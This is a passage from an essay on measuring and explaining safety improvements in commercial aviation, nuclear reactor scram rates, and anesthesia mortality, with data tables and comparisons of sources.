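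The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reports deaths per passenger, which is closer to Barnett's measure. The rate rose from 65 per billion passengers in 2024 to 78 in 2025. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026) attributes 67% of the 2025 deaths, including those of 19 people on the ground, to the Air India crash. Without that crash, the rate would have fallen to about 26 per billion.

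Organizations disagree on whether fatal accidents became more common. FlightGlobal's *How deadly jet crashes affected airliner safety figures in 2025* includes deliberate acts, ICAO covers only scheduled flights, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, along with a few others.

| Source | Fatal accidents in 2024 | Fatal accidents in 2025 |
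|---|---|---|
| FlightGlobal | 16 | 11 |
| ICAO | 10 | 4 |
| IATA | 7 | 8 |
| Airbus | 4 | 3 |

Airbus left the Air India crash out of its count because investigators had not yet established the cause.

Fatal accidents are few enough that chance alone produces large swings in the annual count. If the underlying average is six a year, matching the average in the last five years of IATA data, one would expect between two and 11 in about 96% of years, even with no change in safety.

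It is hard to tell whether progress has slowed since 2022. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) shows the five-year average fatality risk falling from 0.21 in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, then staying between 0.10 and 0.13. Learmount also describes the last ten years as fairly constant, around the best level ever. Between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, IATA's average fell at a rate that would take 37 years to add a nine, slower than Barnett's long-run pace.

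ICAO's numbers look better when 2023 is included, an exceptionally safe year with 72 deaths (ICAO, 2025). Assuming a little over four billion passengers that year, the rate for 2023 to 2025 was about one death per 18 million passengers. That would put the pace of improvement since 2018–2022 at about 32 years per nine, close to the long-run figure. But the rate for 2024 and 2025 alone was one death per 14 million, almost no improvement on 2018–2022, and three years of data are too few to establish the current pace.

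Data for 2026 are still patchy. *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (Angel, 2026) lists only one fatal accident on a commercial aircraft up to June 17, which killed two people on an Air Canada Express flight in New York. The list draws on one website's own news reports and omits at least one fatal crash of an airline's plane. That plane, an ATR 42, was flying for a government fisheries agency when it crashed in Indonesia in January, killing all ten people aboard.

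### Where the gains came from

Barnett measures the trend but does not try to prove what caused it. The best available numbers on causes come from Airbus, which sorts jets into four generations by technology. Its rates are ten-year averages, and those for the two older generations are the last values, from around 1981 and 2008, before the planes became too rare to measure.

| Generation | In service from | Technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
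|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its planes made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Training, airports and air traffic control also improved as newer jets replaced older ones. The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth generations, which both flew in 2025. The newer jets had about one-third the fatal accident rate, a gain of half a nine, though some of that may be because better-run airlines flew them.

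The first improvement was the jet engine, which has fewer moving parts than the large piston engines it replaced and fails less often. Learmount lists better engineering of aircraft and engines among the main reasons flying became safer. The switch to jets accounts for only part of the improvement, since the first jets had about 60 times the fatal accident rate of the newest ones.

Turboprops, which use an engine similar to a jet's to turn a propeller, have more accidents per flight than jets, but most of the gap seems to reflect who operates the planes and where, rather than the engines. From 2021 to 2025, IATA recorded 3.70 accidents per million turboprop flights and 0.98 per million jet flights. Among IATA's member airlines, the rates were much closer, at 1.16 and 0.78.

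The next big gain came from warning pilots when they were in danger of hitting the ground. Crews in cloud or darkness sometimes flew a working plane into a mountain because they didn't know where they were. The first ground-proximity warning systems sounded an alarm if the ground was getting closer too quickly, but they measured this with a radio beam pointed downward, so they could miss a steep slope ahead. Later systems compared the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain, which gave pilots much more time to climb.

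Per flight, Airbus found 87% fewer fatal crashes from controlled flight into terrain in third-generation jets than in second-generation jets, a gain of 0.9 nines against one cause. It credits terrain warnings together with better displays and navigation computers, so the effect of the warnings alone is unclear. The gain in overall safety was smaller. If a third of all fatal accidents had been of this type, an 87% cut would have reduced the total by 29%, or 0.15 nines. The same calculation applied to the causes of telephone outages that Bell's engineers dealt with.

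Fly-by-wire reduced fatal loss-of-control accidents by a similar proportion. The pilot's controls send signals to a computer, which can block a command that would stall the plane or roll it too far. Airbus reports that fourth-generation jets, which have fly-by-wire, have 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than third-generation jets, and 60% fewer fatal accidents in which the plane ran off the runway.

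Old equipment still leads to old kinds of accident. In July 2025, a Russian Antonov An-24 crashed in poor weather about 15 kilometers short of the runway at Tynda. Calder reports in *How safe was air travel in 2025?* that the crew were using a radio beacon approach that most of the industry has replaced with more accurate methods.

Collision avoidance systems let planes detect each other by radio. If two planes are on course to collide, the systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. They don't give these commands close to the ground, where a sudden descent could be fatal, so they couldn't have prevented the Washington collision. FlightGlobal attributes that collision to the design of the airspace, which let helicopters fly beside the approach to a busy runway. According to ICAO, midair collisions accounted for nearly 15% of deaths in 2025.

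By the 1970s, the industry had also recognized how often crews contributed to accidents. Airlines began to teach crew resource management, which trains copilots to challenge a captain's mistake and captains to listen. According to Airbus, this training was standard by the 1980s. More reliable planes have since created a different training problem. Learmount notes that pilots can grow complacent when almost nothing breaks, then face a fault that no checklist covers. Airlines now train them to keep the plane under control first, then work out where it is heading, and only then talk to air traffic control.

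Accident investigation lets every airline learn from one crash if investigators publish what they find, much as Bell could fix a fault found in one exchange across all of them. IATA found final reports for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa, which has the highest accident rate, had completed reports for only 19% of its accidents. The former Soviet region had the highest share, at 81%, but it also has the second-highest accident rate, so publishing reports is evidently not enough to ensure a low one.

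As crashes become rarer, investigators have fewer to learn from, and airlines rely more on near misses and recordings of ordinary flights. Shared data can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. In IATA's incident database, reports of fake GPS signals rose 193% between 2023 and 2025. But someone still has to act on the warning, and according to FlightGlobal, officials had ignored many near-miss reports around Washington in the years before the collision.

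### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX showed that a new plane can lose safety gains that airlines made decades earlier. Boeing fitted this version of the 737 with larger engines, mounted farther forward, which could push the nose up in some maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but part of its flight-control software used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing hadn't described the software in the pilots' manual. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

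Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide, and it didn't carry passengers again in the United States until late 2020. Boeing changed the software to compare the readings from both sensors and stop if they differed. Bell had compared its paired processors in much the same way since 1965.

The two MAX crashes accounted for 23% of the 1,535 deaths FlightGlobal counted from 2018 to 2022. Without those deaths, Barnett's rate for the period would have been roughly one death per 18 million boardings, and the pace of improvement since the previous decade would have been 21 years per nine instead of 31, matching the fastest decade on record. Excluding these crashes is a little unfair, because any period looks better without its worst crashes, but both had the same avoidable cause.

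### What safer flying costs

Flying has become safer without becoming more expensive for passengers. In the United States, inflation-adjusted fares have fallen substantially since the government stopped setting them in 1978. Much of the drop came from competition, fuller planes and more efficient engines, so it doesn't show how much safety cost. Airlines bought jets mainly for speed and, later, for fuel economy, but the jets also had more reliable engines.

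Regulators estimate what a safety rule is worth by putting a value on each death it would prevent. US agencies use a figure somewhat above $10 million. At $10 million, each nine is worth this much to a passenger:

| Improvement in risk per boarding | Value per boarding |
|---|---|
| From 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 3.5 million | $25.71 |
| From 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 35 million | $2.57 |
| From 1 in 35 million to 1 in 350 million | $0.26 |

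As with Google's services, each nine is worth a tenth as much as the last. At the 2018–2022 death rate, preventing every remaining death would be worth only 73 cents per boarding. But airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year, so even the last step in the table would be worth about $1.3 billion annually. Once engineers have designed a better warning system, airlines can install it across the world's fleet, so the design work becomes more worthwhile as traffic grows. Airlines and manufacturers also have reasons to spend more than the value of the lives saved, since a crash drives away customers and the MAX grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars.

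Cost has nevertheless limited some safety rules. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration tightened the limits on how long pilots at passenger airlines could work. It exempted cargo airlines because it judged that the cost of including them would outweigh the benefit. Cargo pilots get just as tired, but their planes carry only a few people, so preventing a crash saves fewer lives.

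## Unplanned shutdowns of nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Airliners crash often enough for researchers to measure safety by counting deaths, but serious reactor accidents are much rarer, so the nuclear industry tracks a far more common event, the scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapidly inserting its control rods. Safety circuits can trigger a scram automatically, or an operator can trigger one by hand.

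A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor scrammed within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread what was happening, so they cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted.

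Over the next two decades, US plants cut their rate of automatic scrams more than tenfold.

### What the scram rate measures

An automatic scram usually means that the safety system worked after something else went wrong. The turbine may have stopped, a feedwater pump may have failed, or a control rod may have slipped out of position. The scram rate therefore reflects how often something goes wrong at a plant and how well its staff operate and maintain it, rather than how often it has accidents.

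Scrams add some risk. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) points out that scrams put extreme stress on equipment. The plant also has to remove the leftover heat after each scram, and the NRC has kept a separate count of scrams in which the normal way of removing it fails.

Scram rates are usually given per 7,000 critical hours, meaning hours in which the chain reaction sustains itself. That is about a year of operation at 80% availability, according to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), a notice to plant owners. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 critical hours would have a rate of 1.75.

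### From seven scrams to fewer than one

In 1980 the median plant had 7.3 automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The institute is the industry's trade association, but its figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which collects the same measures internationally.

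No single source covers the whole period. In a letter reproduced in Taylor's *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989), INPO's president, Zack Pate, reports that unplanned shutdowns fell 3.5-fold from 1980 to 1988. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) puts the fall by 1995 at almost 90%. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives NRC averages from 1999. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 464 automatic scrams since 2011, or about 30 a year across slightly fewer than 100 reactors.

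| Year | Automatic scrams | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 7.3 | Median, per 7,000 critical hours |
| 1988 | About 2.1 | Calculated from the 3.5-fold fall |
| 1995 | About 0.8 | Calculated from the fall of almost 90% |
| 1999 | 0.64 | Average per reactor per year |
| 2003 | 0.75 | Average per reactor per year |
| 2008 | 0.29 | Average per reactor per year |
| 2011–2026 | About 0.3 | Calculated average per reactor per year |

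A reactor that runs 90% of the year operates for about 7,900 hours, so the later figures would be roughly a tenth lower if expressed per 7,000 hours.

The first nine took a little over 15 years, and the pace was much the same before and after 1988. Progress then slowed sharply. A line fitted to the NRC's averages for 1999 to 2008 gives about 36 years per nine, and there has been little or no progress since 2008. Measured from 1999–2001 to the average for 2011–2026, the pace was nearly 70 years per nine.

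Counts of all unplanned shutdowns, including those that operators started by hand, fell in much the same way, quickly at first and then more slowly. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists 285 in 1988, 80 in 1998 and 48 in 2019. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 46 in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. At the average rate from 1988 to 1998, adding a nine would take 18 years. At the rate from 1998–2000 to 2020–2022, it would take 68 years, or about 80 after allowing for the reactors that closed.

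The industry's own summaries make the plateau hard to see because they report a median of zero automatic scrams per plant from 1998 on. The median can be zero while scrams continue, because it only requires that more than half of reactors have none. If scrams occur at random and average 0.64 per reactor per year, 53% of reactors will have none in a given year.

Changes in what counts as a scram can also create or hide a trend. In 1984 an NRC official said that average scrams per plant had risen from 5.5 in 1980–82 to 6.5 in 1983. INPO concluded that the 1983 figure included manual shutdowns and startup tests, which the earlier figure left out. The average had fallen when both periods were counted the same way.

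A single event can also distort a year's figure. The rise in 2003 coincided with the August blackout in the Northeast, which shut down nine US reactors at once. In 1997, by contrast, ten reactors didn't run at all, so they couldn't scram.

### Comparing plants with their neighbors

INPO held its first workshop for utility chief executives in May 1980. Pat Haggerty, who had served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, told them not to be satisfied until they could measure the progress of the whole industry and of each company.

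Doing so took several years. In November 1984, INPO gave the executives a report with 45 measures for the industry and for their own plants. It then asked each company to set goals for 1990 on the most important ones, including automatic scrams. INPO suggested baseline goals that most plants should be able to reach in time, and the companies' own goals were, on average, stricter on every measure.

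Pate's letter describes this as a way to encourage "healthy competition". Teams of experienced nuclear staff also visited each plant, about every 18 months in the early 1980s. INPO relied on these visits more than on the numbers, which could lag behind a plant's real condition by months or even years. Airlines learn from one another mainly through published accident reports, whereas nuclear executives also had to explain to their peers why their plant was doing worse.

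Plant crews practiced on control-room simulators, where they could rehearse failures they might never see at work. INPO pressed its members to find and correct the causes of unnecessary scrams. It also had them look for single-point vulnerabilities, which are components that can shut down the plant by failing alone. If one bad sensor can stop a feedwater pump, a plant can install three and have the pump stop only when at least two of them signal a problem.

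Idaho National Laboratory found that the reactor protection system, itself safety equipment, was the second most common cause of scrams, after feedwater problems. The overwhelming majority of the scrams it caused happened during maintenance or testing, and the laboratory suggested that plants might be able to test it much less often. Bell's engineers had a similar problem with recovery programs that caused telephone outages.

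It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. As Pate argued, scrams were clearly falling before NRC began tracking them formally in 1987. But NRC was also imposing new safety requirements after the accident, and more than 40 new plants opened between 1980 and 1998. Every US nuclear utility took part in INPO's program, so there are no US plants outside it for comparison.

The plateau is easier to explain. When the NRC introduced a new plant oversight system in 2000, it used performance in 1997 and 1998 to set the scram threshold at a level that about 95% of plants already met. A plant that stayed at that level without improving faced no extra inspections for its scrams. This works a little like Google's error budget, except that a regulator set the target. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement* (2000) already raised the question of whether the industry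 had gone as far as it could without new ideas.

### What fewer scrams cost and saved

The extra staff and safety work of the 1980s raised operating and maintenance costs, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. The institute gives no total for the decade, so we can't work out the cost of the first nine.

Operating and maintenance costs then fell while reliability was still improving. In 1996 dollars, they dropped from 1.76 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1990 to 1.36 cents in 1996, and total shutdowns fell from 225 to 138 a year. Greater output helped by spreading the same salaries over more electricity, but utilities must also have been spending less per reactor. To explain the whole drop, output per reactor would have had to rise 29% by 1996. Even by 2000, the share of their maximum output that reactors produced had risen only 27%, from 70.2% to 89.1%, according to EIA, the US government's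 energy statistics agency.

INPO's median capability factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant is able to supply, rose from 62.7% in 1980 to 91.1% in 2000, so the same equipment could supply 45% more electricity. Fewer scrams explain only part of the increase, because plants also cut refueling time by about two-thirds. In 1988 INPO estimated that fewer scrams, better thermal efficiency and less radioactive waste were together saving the industry $900 million a year, or somewhat under $9 million per reactor.

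Later nines are worth much less to nuclear plants, as they are to Google and the airlines. According to NukeWorker, reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. If a plant produced nothing for those 11 days, which overstates the loss, cutting scrams from 7.3 a year to 0.73 would save 72 days of production a year. The next nine would save seven days, and the one after that less than a day.

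### When utilities sold their reactors

Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of US commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Owners now lost an hour of sales for every hour a reactor was shut down, and some policymakers worried that the profit motive would lead the new owners to neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that both groups shared. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also generated more electricity. The unsafe events she counted included unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions by the regulator (LSE, 2014). She describes the estimates as noisy, because such events are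 rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of earlier research and found much smaller, less significant effects. The result also depended heavily on whether the data included 2008 and 2009. The sales probably didn't make scrams more common, and may have made them a little rarer.

Hausman's method can't explain the big improvement of the 1980s and early 1990s, because the median plant sale took place in 2001. It can't measure INPO's effect either, because the sold and unsold plants all belonged to INPO. It also depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend if no plants had been sold.

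### Could plants manage the number?

A plant can reduce its scrams by fixing its pumps, but also by leaving a reactor running when it should be shut down. In 1985 Pate wrote, "We cannot afford to have any operator feel concern over initiating a scram." In 1989 he was worried enough about operators delaying shutdowns to ask the NRC to stop emphasizing scrams and to stop publishing counts of manual ones.

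Pate compared NRC's pressure to an aviation regulator pushing pilots to fly on schedule. INPO had reviewed 61 of NRC's recent plant assessments and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often with a demand or a hint that the plant should have fewer. Operators had been slow to shut down reactors in several incidents since early 1988, though he conceded he couldn't attribute the delays to NRC.

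His best evidence concerned a different measure, the backlog of repair requests. After an NRC regional office pressed one plant to reduce its backlog, staff became reluctant to file requests. A visiting INPO team then found that an exceptionally large share of the faults it noticed had never been entered in the repair system. The backlog had presumably shrunk, but the plant was in worse shape than its records showed.

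INPO had an interest in this argument, because it wanted the industry to keep control of performance measures. NRC's staff replied that misuse wasn't widespread but agreed to clarify their guidance. The complaint came up again in 2000, and NRC ran a six-month trial of a measure that counted any rapid unplanned shutdown, whether or not it was a scram. NRC kept the old measure because it concluded that the new one would be less effective and no better at preventing bad incentives.

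The number of automatic scrams is harder to manipulate than a repair backlog. If an operator hesitates to shut the reactor down, the safety circuits will usually do it, and the event still counts. A technician could make those circuits less sensitive, which Pate also feared, but that is riskier and easier for an inspector to detect.

If operators had become afraid to shut reactors down by hand, manual scrams should have become a smaller share of all scrams. Their share was probably between a fifth and a third in 1988, judging from the figures above, and has been 40% since 2011. This is some rough evidence against Pate's fear. It also means that counting only automatic scrams slightly overstates the improvement, because some crews may now shut down by hand just before the circuits would have done it.

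### Whether the plants became safer

Other measures improved along with scrams. Emergency safety system activations fell from 0.29 per reactor in 1999 to 0.14 in 2008, about the same proportion as automatic scrams. The NRC reports that the average number of significant reactor events has stayed near zero for more than 25 years, though a measure already near zero can't show much further progress. Accidents to workers fell by nearly 80% between 1980 and 1997, and operators' hesitation to scram can't explain that drop.

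Engineers estimate the risk of core damage by listing the events that could start an accident, estimating how often each occurs, multiplying that frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail to cope, and adding up the results. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that the average estimate has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s, but part of that drop came from improvements in the models.

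To remove that effect, the institute ran the NRC's current models of six plant types with old and new data on upsets and equipment. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8, averaging 4.3, which is a rate of about 45 years per nine. Plant modifications and better procedures would add to the gain.

Even this estimate isn't an independent check on the scram rate, because scrams are among the events that the models start from. Fewer scrams lower the estimate even if nothing else at the plant has changed. Rarer upsets alone reduced the estimate threefold, and more reliable components alone reduced it about twofold. The reduction from more reliable components is the better sign that plants became safer, because it doesn't depend on how often they scram.

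## Deaths caused by anesthesia, and the dispute over how far they fell

A reactor's instruments record every scram, but doctors have to judge whether anesthesia caused a death, often when the patient was already very ill and the surgeon might also have made a mistake. The failure rate depends on those judgments, and anesthesiologists have argued for decades about how far it fell.

*Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (Beecher and Todd, 1954) was the first large count. It reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. About one patient in 75 died, mostly from the disease that brought them to the hospital. Anesthesia killed one in 1,560, or 64 per 100,000, which is 3.2 nines. In 1952, anesthesia caused 2.4 times as many deaths as polio.

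### Most of a nine by the 1980s

*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering 21.4 million general anesthetics. The table gives the paper's figures for deaths per million anesthetics and the gain in nines calculated from them.

| Period | Anesthesia alone | Anesthesia contributed | Any cause |
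|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 650 | 10,603 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 | 323 | 4,533 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 | 143 | 1,176 |
| Nines gained | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Most of the early studies date from the 1950s and 1960s, so the periods are roughly 20 years apart. Deaths due to anesthesia alone therefore fell by one nine in about 40 years, but more than four-fifths of that nine came in the first 20. The pace was about 24 years per nine in the first 20 years and 108 in the next 20. A line the researchers fitted through the individual studies gives 43 years per nine.

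The other two columns show no such slowdown. Deaths to which anesthesia contributed fell by about 0.3 nines in each step, and deaths from any cause fell faster in the second step than in the first.

Bainbridge and colleagues also split the studies by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. All the early data on deaths due to anesthesia alone came from developed countries, where the rate fell from 357 per million to 32 and then to 25. The first drop added a full nine and the second only 0.1, which could be chance. In developing countries the rate was 101 per million in the 1970s and 1980s and 141 in the 1990s and 2000s. That rise could also be chance, but in the later period developing countries were about three-quarters of a nine behind developed ones.

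Some of the gap may come from differences in patients, since hospitals in poorer countries tend to operate on more people with injuries and advanced disease. There are also few early studies from these countries. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* (Braz, Braz and colleagues, 2020) includes only one from before 1990, with nine anesthesia-related deaths. The death rate later fell from 1.75 to 0.67 per 10,000, but with so few deaths the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anesthesia-related cardiac arrests are more common, and their rate clearly fell, from 14.4 to 3.9 per 10,000.

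Koga, El Dib and colleagues (2015) studied 21 countries in *Anesthesia-Related and Perioperative Cardiac Arrest in Low- and High-Income Countries* and found that cardiac arrests related to anesthesia fell from 2.3 to 0.7 per 10,000 in richer countries after 1990. This gain of half a nine suggests that anesthesia kept getting safer there even while deaths due to anesthesia alone barely changed.

### The Institute of Medicine's figure

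In 1999 *To Err Is Human*, a report on medical errors by the Institute of Medicine, an influential US advisory body, described a much more impressive improvement. It put anesthesia deaths at 2 per 10,000 in the 1980s and about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000 by the time of the report. That would be 1.6 to 1.8 nines in under 20 years, or about one every ten years. Anesthesiologists readily repeated the claim. Joshi (2005) included it in an article on what made the specialty a model of safety, and *Patient Safety: It's in Our Heritage* presented it to the profession's own members.

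The institute's reference didn't identify the studies behind its numbers. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) collected 23 published rates of anesthesia-related death and found no downward trend. The lowest rate he found for any kind of anesthesia death was 1 in 200,200, and it counted only fairly healthy patients who died during surgery from anesthesia alone. Lagasse suspected that the institute had compared this narrow rate with a broad one from the 1980s.

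Lagasse also had records from two university hospital networks, covering 184,472 anesthetics between 1992 and 1999. Reviewers there decided that errors by anesthesia staff had contributed to 14 deaths, or about one per 13,000 anesthetics. He concluded that mortality had been fairly stable in recent decades and that the evidence didn't support the reported decline.

Jeffrey Cooper and David Gaba replied the same year in an editorial, "No myth: anesthesia is a model for addressing patient safety". They conceded that anesthesia still needed to become safer for less healthy patients. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, had already warned that the overall improvement might be smaller than the one claimed for healthy people having routine surgery. He thought the specialty's most important contribution might be making safety a normal subject of professional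 work. He was secretary of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which did much to bring this about. The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Lagasse also credited the field with many safety advances.

Lagasse was right about the institute's figure, but he didn't show that anesthesia had stopped improving. Mixing studies with different definitions can hide a real decline or create a false one. National surveys in France suggest that the rate of deaths caused by anesthesia there fell about tenfold between 1978–1982 and 1999, or one nine in 19 years.

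### How a definition makes a nine

*Perianesthetic and Anesthesia-Related Mortality in a Southeastern United States Population* (2018) covers 785,467 procedures at one US group practice between 2011 and 2016, and shows how much the death rate depends on which deaths are counted. Three anesthesiologists reviewed each death within 48 hours.

| What counts as a failure | Deaths | Per 100,000 | Nines |
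|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia was the only cause | 4 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Reviewers couldn't rule out anesthesia as a cause | 22 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Any death within 48 hours | 592 | 75 | 3.1 |

The same doctors and patients can produce anything from three nines to more than five, depending on how deaths from anesthesia are defined. Comparing an old study that used the second definition with a new one that used the first, without adjusting for the difference, would show a gain of 0.7 nines even if anesthesia had become no safer.

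Older data have the same problem. *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* (Phillips, Frazier and colleagues, 1960) judged anesthesia to be the principal cause of 6.3% of 1,024 postoperative deaths and a contributing cause of another 12.9%, so including the contributing cases triples the count. US death certificates from 1999 to 2005 list anesthesia 2,211 times, but only 241 times as the underlying cause. That is about a ninefold difference, or almost one nine of reliability.

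Reviewers often can't say what caused a death. In Hall and Dutton (2014), *What is the Incidence and Common Cause of Anesthetic Death in 2014?*, Richard Dutton gives the example of a patient who has a fatal heart attack the day after an operation. The anesthesiologist managed the patient's blood pressure, the surgeon put the body under stress, a nurse forgot to give the heart medication, and the patient may have had a bad heart to begin with. Lagasse's reviewers never blamed a death on anesthesia alone, so by the narrowest definition his hospitals had no anesthetic deaths. Reviewers' standards can also rise over time. If reviewers start to treat outcomes they once accepted as bad luck as errors, the recorded rate can stay flat while care improves.

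The size of the fall also depends on how long after surgery deaths are counted. Braz and colleagues cite a Brazilian hospital where twice as many patients had died by 24 hours after surgery as during it, and a Korean study where eight times as many had. In *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, a review of 35 studies, deaths around the time of the operation fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 since. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292, a difference that could be due to chance. Some patients who would once have died during surgery may now die days or weeks later, though the two measures come from different sets of studies.

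The mix of patients also affects the death rate. Anesthesiologists grade patients from 1, for healthy, to 5, for someone who will probably die without the operation. Bainbridge and colleagues found 557 deaths per million from all causes in grade 1 and 273,534 in grade 5, a gap of 2.7 nines. If a hospital that treated only grade 2 patients filled half its beds with grade 3 patients, its death rate would nearly quadruple at the average rates for those grades, even with the same quality of care. Surgical patients became sicker over the decades, so the pooled figures probably understate how much safer anesthesia became for any given patient.

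Counting malpractice claims instead of deaths can also make reliability appear to improve by a nine. G. L. Zeitlin compared deaths at a Massachusetts practice with claims to a malpractice insurer. The practice had 15 deaths in 69,291 anesthetics from 1955 to 1964. From 1977 to 1984, the insurer had 31 claims for anesthesia deaths, and Zeitlin estimated that its doctors gave 1.92 million anesthetics. The rate appeared to fall from 2.16 to 0.16 per 10,000, or 1.1 nines in about 21 years.

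Richard Keenan, who reviewed the comparison in *From the Literature* (1990), objected that many deaths never lead to a claim, and that studies in Finland, Canada and France were still finding 1 or 2 deaths per 10,000. Lagasse's data allow a rough correction. Three of his 14 anesthesia-related deaths led to legal action within a year. If the same share applied in Massachusetts, 31 claims would mean about 145 deaths, or 0.75 per 10,000, and Zeitlin's gain would shrink to less than half a nine. Three cases are too few for a reliable correction, but deaths that never led to a claim could easily account for half the gain.

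### Recent estimates

A clinical handbook, Unbound Medicine's *Safety in Anesthesia*, puts anesthetic mortality in the developed world at 0.5 to 1 per 100,000. If that range describes deaths due to anesthesia alone around 2020, developed countries would have added 1.6 to 1.9 nines since about 1960, or one every 32 to 39 years. They would also have made more progress after 2000 than in the 20 years before.

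The US group practice is at the low end of the range, but its rate is based on only four deaths, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 per 100,000. Smaller studies are even less able to measure it. Sato, Ida and colleagues (2020), in *Perianesthetic death*, reviewed ten years of records at a Japanese university hospital and found 41 deaths within 48 hours among 46,378 patients. At the handbook's rate, anesthesia alone would kill one patient there about every 20 to 40 years.

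### What made anesthesia safer

When Hannah Greener died two minutes into her operation in the 1840s, her doctor could monitor her only by looking at her and perhaps feeling her pulse (APSF, 1999). Anesthesiologists now use a pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Either can warn, before the heart stops, that a patient isn't getting air.

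The timing fits poorly with the usual explanation that these monitors made anesthesia safer. According to Koga and colleagues, even richer countries didn't use them routinely until the 1980s. Harvard's hospitals wrote the first monitoring standards in that decade, and APSF dates from 1985. Bainbridge and colleagues point out that death rates were already falling steadily before these efforts. They suggest better training, drugs and techniques, and more careful selection of patients as possible causes, but the studies they pooled weren't detailed enough to test these explanations.

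The largest randomized trial of pulse oximetry, with about 20,000 patients, found no difference in deaths between those who had an oximeter and those who didn't. That is weak evidence against oximeters. If anesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, we would expect one such death in each group, so even a device that prevented half of these deaths would have made no visible difference. A trial would need nearly a million patients to have a good chance of detecting that effect, or nearly ten million if anesthesia kills one patient in 100,000.

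Gaba therefore wrote in 2000 that no study had been big enough to prove that the monitors improve outcomes, though he and most of his colleagues believed they did. In *Anesthesia Safety*, Gravenstein (1995) mocked the demand for proof by inventing a malpractice trial. The defendant has used ether and a finger on the pulse, and his lawyer argues he deserves praise for refusing to waste money on unproven equipment.

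Gas connectors that fit only the right outlet hardly need a trial, because they physically stop anyone from attaching a hose to the wrong gas. Monitors still depend on someone responding to them, and Gaba reported that even with modern monitors in place, patients continued to die after doctors put a breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. Simulators let anesthesiologists practice for such emergencies, but in 2000 only a tiny minority had access to advanced simulation training, so it can't explain much of the earlier decline.

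Lawsuits gave the profession a financial reason to improve. Malpractice insurance for US anesthesiologists became so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s that some feared they wouldn't be able to get it, and Gaba credits the crisis with making ordinary clinicians take safety seriously. The crisis, too, came after much of the first nine had been added.

### What safer anesthesia cost

Nobody seems to have added up what hospitals spent on monitors, training and extra staff, so the cost of each added nine is unknown. APSF spent only about $1.5 million on research grants in the program's first 13 years, which led to 159 publications. Joshi reports that annual malpractice premiums later fell by more than $10,000 per anesthesiologist. At Zeitlin's estimate of 800 anesthetics a year, that saves more than $12.50 per patient, which would pay for at least some of the equipment.

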